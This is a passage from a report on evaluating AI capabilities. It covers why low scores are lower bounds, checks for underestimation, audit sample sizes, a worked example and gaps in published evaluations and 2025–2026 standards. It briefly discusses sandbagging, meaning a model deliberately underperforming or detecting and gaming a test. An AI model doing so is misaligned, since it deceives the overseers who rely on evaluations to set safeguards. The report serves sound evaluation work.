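Even 87.2%, the rate with the most generous allowance for missing reagents, is not an upper bound on GPT-6's capability. GPT-6's other 640 failures still count as failures in that rate, and a better prompt or more attempts might turn some of them into successes.

The upper end of a confidence interval has the same limitation. It is almost always above E[S], the long-run score under the evaluator's procedure. Under the conditions for a lower bound, the capability C is also at or above E[S], but the calculation doesn't determine whether C is above or below the upper end of the interval. For example, the shirt-folding robot scored far above the top of its interval after further training. Sharma and Chopra overlooked this possibility when they treated repeated failures in obscure programming languages as a hard ceiling.

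This matters for safety because saying that a model can't do something dangerous means claiming an upper bound on its ability. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks. A valid lower bound of 30% shows that the model needs those safeguards, but a lower bound of 5% doesn't rule it out, because the model may still be able to complete more than 20% of the tasks.

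In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end of that interval reflects uncertainty within METR's test, and someone with better tools might get better performance from the model. METR also based its judgement that the model was low-risk on other evidence, including that there was no critical change in the model's design or training incentives.

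An evaluator who wants an upper bound has to meet different conditions. False failures must not outweigh false passes, the test must cover the dangerous tasks, and the evaluator must use the upper end of the interval. The hardest condition is that the evaluator's best procedure must do at least as well as anything a later user could find within the stated budget. No test can prove this, but evaluators can make it more plausible by giving themselves advantages most users won't have, such as permission to train the model further or access to a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Even then, the bound may stop holding when someone invents a better tool.

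Another approach is to estimate what a model could achieve from other developers' results with similar models. In the same study that looked for inflated AIME scores, Zhang and colleagues used results from thousands of public models to estimate the scores developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of computation. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also held for newer ones, with the share of models below it off by less than two percentage points.

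On the hardest MATH problems, however, the estimated limit on attainable scores kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it went from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true limit could be higher than their estimate if a better training method is rare among the models they studied. About 2% of models also score above the estimated limit by design, so it is useful for forecasting but can't show that a particular model is incapable.

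### Whether claims of inability are still testable

If a low score is only ever a lower bound, no evaluation can show that a model can't do something, because an evaluator can explain away any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. But some models really are weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored low in Brainfuck, and the help that the researchers gave it did not reveal a large hidden ability.

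But calling a score a lower bound doesn't imply that there is a large hidden ability. A capability of at least 5% may be exactly 5%. Someone who believes it is closer to 80% needs separate evidence, ideally a specific obstacle and a measured improvement after its removal. A retest of GPT-6 with the reagents listed, for example, might show that such a belief is false.

A claim that a model can't do a task can also be tested if it states a budget. "No method can make this model succeed" is too vague to test, but one valid counterexample would refute "No team can get it above 10% with a week of work, $10,000 of computing and no further training." Each serious attempt that fails supports the second claim somewhat, though less if all the attempts share the same weakness.

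The objection is stronger when someone suspects sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a determined sceptic could blame any failure on it, and perhaps no test could settle the dispute.

Manski argues that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision-maker can act without choosing among them. He favours minimax regret, which means comparing each option with the best choice in hindsight and picking the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Suppose a safeguard uses 1 unit of resources and fully prevents a harm of 20 units that would occur if the model had the dangerous ability. Adding the safeguard wastes at most 1 unit, while leaving it out could lose 19 more than necessary, so a decision-maker following this rule would add it. If the harm were only 1.5 units, leaving the safeguard out could lose at most 0.5 more than necessary, so the decision-maker would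 leave it out.

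## How to detect the bias and report the result

An evaluator who gets a low score can look for the cause with a series of checks, starting with one that needs no new model runs. The evaluator can stop early if a valid lower bound already settles the decision the test is meant to inform.

### Six checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to split the existing results by task type and by whether each task contains everything a solver needs. The evaluator should label the tasks before looking at the results, because someone who knows which tasks the model failed will tend to find something missing in them. If scores are low only where inputs are missing, the missing inputs are the likely cause. If scores are low on rare task types with complete inputs, the cause may be scarce training data, or those types may be harder. When the rare tasks are also the incomplete ones, as with oxidations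 in the chemistry test, the split can't separate the effects of scarcity and missing inputs. Similar scores across all groups don't show that the test is sound, since a bad prompt can lower every group's score equally.

The next check is to set the same problem in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. If a model solves a problem in Python but not in Brainfuck, it fails because of the language rather than the difficulty of the problem, although this doesn't show whether it never learned Brainfuck or isn't using what it learned. If it fails both versions, the problem is probably too hard for it under the evaluation procedure used. The problems should be new, because a model may remember the familiar version of a well-known problem along with its answer, which would exaggerate the gap between the two forms.

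Reading the failed attempts takes more time. Evaluators should read a random sample, because the strangest failures are tempting to pick but are the least typical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to sort the problems they find into categories. For large tests, it suggests also scanning the records with keyword searches and language models, and having people check a sample of the resulting labels.

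Which part of a benchmark to check first depends on its subject. In Wang and colleagues' audit of 168 benchmarks, instructions caused 65% of the major problems in maths tests, where scoring usually only requires comparing an answer with a key. In information retrieval tests, 57% of the problems were in the scoring.

Some faults, such as a company serving a weakened version of the model, are hard to see in the records, so it's worth comparing a small first run with the developer's published score and investigating any large difference.

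A fourth check is whether anyone can pass the task. The reference solution is quick to run, and if it fails, the model's failure means little until someone finds out why. If it passes, a person who has seen only what the model sees should try the task, to catch unstated requirements. If this person also passes, the task is fair for someone with the same tools and time, but a programmer's success with a debugger and a whole afternoon doesn't show that a model could do the task in a single reply.

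If information is missing, the evaluator can restore it and run the same tasks again. A large rise in the score means the missing information caused many of the failures. If the score stays low, either the model has a real weakness or some other obstacle remains. The restored information must be something a real solver would have, which rules out, for example, a reagent inferred from the recorded product.

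The check that takes the most resources is to add tools, attempts or practice, preferably one at a time. If the score really rises, the first score was too low for a budget that allows the change. If it doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence of a limit, but it is stronger evidence if the change removed an obstacle that the evaluator had seen in the failures. Evaluators comparing several models should give them all the same practice.

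Small changes in the score may be luck, since many models pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose that, on a test of 200 tasks, a model with a new tool solves 30 tasks it had failed and fails 10 it had solved. The net gain is 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(30 + 10) ≈ 12 tasks, so the real gain is probably between 4 and 16 percentage points.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets to keep the choice of prompt from inflating the score. Two to five tasks are for first experiments, 70% to 80% are for tuning the procedure, and the remaining 20% to 30% are for the reported result. It calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a starting point, and evaluators using a very large benchmark can reserve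 a larger share for the reported result.

### How many results to read

Let q be the share of recorded failures that are wrong, because of either a false failure or a broken task. To estimate q to within a margin d with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to read about

n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / d²

randomly chosen failures. The evaluator doesn't know q in advance, so it has to be a guess, perhaps from an audit of a similar benchmark.

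| Expected share of wrong failures | Failures to read for ±10 points | For ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 49 | 196 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

If a test has few failures, a smaller sample is enough. With N failures in total, the required sample size falls from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), so 196 becomes about 110 for a test with 250 failures.

The acceptable margin of error in the audit depends on the score, and lower scores require larger audits. If the estimated share of false failures is off by d, the corrected success rate S is off by about (1 − S)d. An error of ten points in the audit would change a score of 90% by only one point, but a score of 20% by eight.

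Even if an audit finds that n randomly chosen failures are all genuine, the share of all failures that are not genuine, q, could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 10% after 30 clean results and 1% after 300. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.84/n, because it allows for errors in both directions.

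These margins don't cover disagreement between reviewers, so it helps to have two people judge each case separately and to report both totals.

### The price of splitting a score

Splitting a score leaves fewer tasks in each group. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that this problem is unavoidable when the groups have nothing in common. To estimate a model's performance to within ε in each of m unrelated settings, an evaluator may need a number of samples that grows in proportion to

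m / ε²

The proof uses a model whose success rate in each setting is slightly above or slightly below one half, decided by a separate coin toss for each setting. Results in one setting therefore provide no information about the others. With n samples across m settings, at least one setting gets no more than n/m on average, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² samples to tell whether the model's success rate there is above or below one half. The same limit applies even if the evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers, or measures only how the model does in its worst setting, which may be all that a safety evaluator wants to know.

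An evaluator needs up to 385 tasks to estimate one overall rate to within five points, and up to 3,850 to do the same for each of ten unrelated task types. To be 95% sure that all ten estimates are that accurate at once, the evaluator needs about 7,900. So it makes sense to use a few broad groups and to choose them before looking at the results. With twenty small groups, one or two are likely to look weak by chance.

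Overlapping settings require fewer samples, because one sample can be used for several of them. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap by how well a single pool of test items can represent every setting. If the pool represents them all well, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of m.

Different users of one model often overlap in this way. Ten companies may need different mixes of the same three task types, and an evaluator who has measured the three rates can work out a figure for each company. If v_t is the share of type t in a company's work, and the test measured a rate s_t on n_t tasks of that type, the reweighted rate is

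Σ v_t s_t ± 1.96 · √( Σ v_t² s_t(1 − s_t) / n_t )

This assumes that the company's tasks of each type are about as hard as the test's. The margin widens when most of the weight falls on a type with few test tasks.

### An invented evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 new programming tasks that the model can't have seen in training. The evaluator splits them into halves with the same mix of task types, uses one half to look for problems and keeps the other for the final result. In the first run, the model has one attempt at each task and can't run its programs. It solves 250 of the 500 tasks, or 50%.

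Splitting the score by task type shows that the model solves 80% of ordinary Python tasks, but only 20% of tasks in a rare language and 20% of Python tasks that refer to a data file the benchmark doesn't include. When the evaluator poses the 150 rare-language problems in Python instead, the model solves 120, so the problems themselves are not the main difficulty.

The evaluator then reads 100 of the 250 failures. Most of the rare-language programs contain small mistakes that a single run would have exposed. On tasks without the data file, the model usually guessed the file's format incorrectly. The reference solutions pass on all these tasks, but their authors had the file. A programmer who has only the instruction can't solve these tasks either.

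The evaluator finds the original file for 80 of the 100 affected tasks, and with those files restored the model solves 59 of the 80, up from 17. On the rare-language tasks, giving the model eight attempts raises the share solved at least once only from 20% to 24%, while giving it an interpreter raises the success rate to 68% with one submission. The evaluator therefore chooses a procedure that includes the interpreter and the restored files, and runs it once on the held-out half of the tasks. In that half too, 20 of the data files are lost, so the evaluator excludes those tasks.

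| Task type | First run | Final run, other half | 95% interval for final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, complete | 200 of 250 (80%) | 210 of 250 (84%) | 78.9% to 88.0% |
| Rare language, complete | 30 of 150 (20%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 62.2% to 76.8% |
| Python, data file missing at first | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 64.5% to 83.2% |
| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 375 of 480 (78.1%) | 74.2% to 81.6% |

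Before reporting 74.2% as a lower bound, the evaluator has to check that false passes haven't inflated the result. A review of all 105 failures finds eight false failures and three broken tasks. A random sample of 150 passes contains no false ones, so the share of false passes is probably below 3/150, or 2%. At that rate, at most seven or eight of the 375 passes are false, and the eight false failures offset them. The model therefore solved at least 375 tasks, and 74.2% remains a valid lower bound. The check on the passes has a 5% risk of error and the lower end of the interval has a 2.5% risk, so the chance that the bound is wrong is at most about 7.5%.

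The best single estimate is a little higher than the reported rate. Counting the eight false failures as passes and removing the three broken tasks gives 383 of 477, or 80.3%, if none of the passes is false.

The evaluator could report the result like this:

> The model solved 375 of 480 programming tasks (78.1%, 95% interval 74.2% to 81.6%). It ran at high reasoning effort with one submission per task, unlimited use of an interpreter, a limit of 200,000 tokens per task and no further training. The test excludes 20 tasks whose data file is lost. The scorer wrongly failed eight solutions, and three tasks were unsolvable. A check of 150 passes found no false ones, though up to about 2% of passes could be false. The evaluator offers 74.2% as a lower bound on capability for this mix of tasks and this budget.

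If the sample had contained ten false passes, there would probably be about 25 in all, compared with eight false failures. The evaluator would then have to lower the bound or stop calling the result a bound.

The report should be equally open about exclusions. A reader who wants a figure for all 500 tasks can count the 20 excluded ones as failures, which gives 75.0% with a lower end of 71.0%. Readers can also use the table by task type to calculate a figure for their own mix of work. For a company that works 80% in the rare language and 20% in ordinary Python, the final run implies 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 84% = 72.8%, give or take 5.9 points. The first run would have implied 32%.

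### What academic papers disclose

Few published evaluations come close to this level of detail. In *Frontier Lag*, a study first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic papers from 2022 to April 2026 and got 112,303 records. They used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that test a named language model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For 4,766 of these, they could also extract details from the full text.

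| Detail | Share of full-text papers that state it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026. Papers name the model more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier check of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

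A test can be sound even if the paper doesn't report every setting. For example, a paper that never mentions tools may describe a test without them, which could be the right choice. But readers can't tell whether the model failed with a search engine or without one, and these failures support very different conclusions. The problem gets worse when people generalise from the results. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts contain a conclusion about AI in general, not just the models tested.

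Many of those models were also out of date. The researchers compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the gap was only 3.52 points.

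The study found no clear evidence that papers with negative findings tested weaker models than other papers did. It also didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how many published failures would disappear with a better model or procedure. An illustration in the paper lowers a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades. Six of the steps are estimates and the other three also involve a change of model, so the total drop isn't a measured loss.

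### What companies' reports leave out

AI companies publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities when they release a model, and an underestimate can affect decisions about safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticise these reports for often omitting basic details of method. They note that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that made the model refuse.

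Scores from the same period show how much the missing details can matter. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of this kind with one attempt, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its test couldn't support that conclusion. Critics chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often companies' scores are this far off.

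Several reports also omitted what result would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI judged that its models did not do well enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, while its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough. Without that threshold, a reader can't tell whether a plausible underestimate would have changed the conclusion.

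### Guidance and standards from 2025 and 2026

In the European Union, the main document is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose the most serious risks. The code defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This is close to the definition of capability used here, except that the code uses "likely" instead of a stated budget. In the glossary, deception by a model includes detecting a test and underperforming on it.

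According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods that minimise underestimates and match what potential misusers could do. Signing is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the law. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began in August 2026.

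The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a company to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The company has to publish only a summary with high-level results, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a low score reflects weak elicitation.

The US agency NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 for public comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guide on this draft. The guide recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, keep full records of inputs and outputs, name the company that served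 the model, document every change to the prompts, including discarded ones, and measure the components of a skill separately. It does not specify which of these steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

The most detailed requirements for published reports are in STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. To meet the minimum on elicitation, a report must describe the prompts and how answers were sampled, and say whether the model had tools or extra software around it. Full credit also requires details such as time and token limits, sampling settings and how the evaluators designed the prompts. Other items cover which safeguards were active, the number of runs, uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. If some details would help an attacker, the company can show them to an outside body,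 such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

STREAM's checklist has no separate item for scores by task type or for the number of false passes and false failures, so a report could satisfy it without showing the two weak groups in the invented evaluation.

It does ask developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set these thresholds before the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on questions about laboratory problems counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. That reasoning holds only if the test procedure lets the model use what it has learned.
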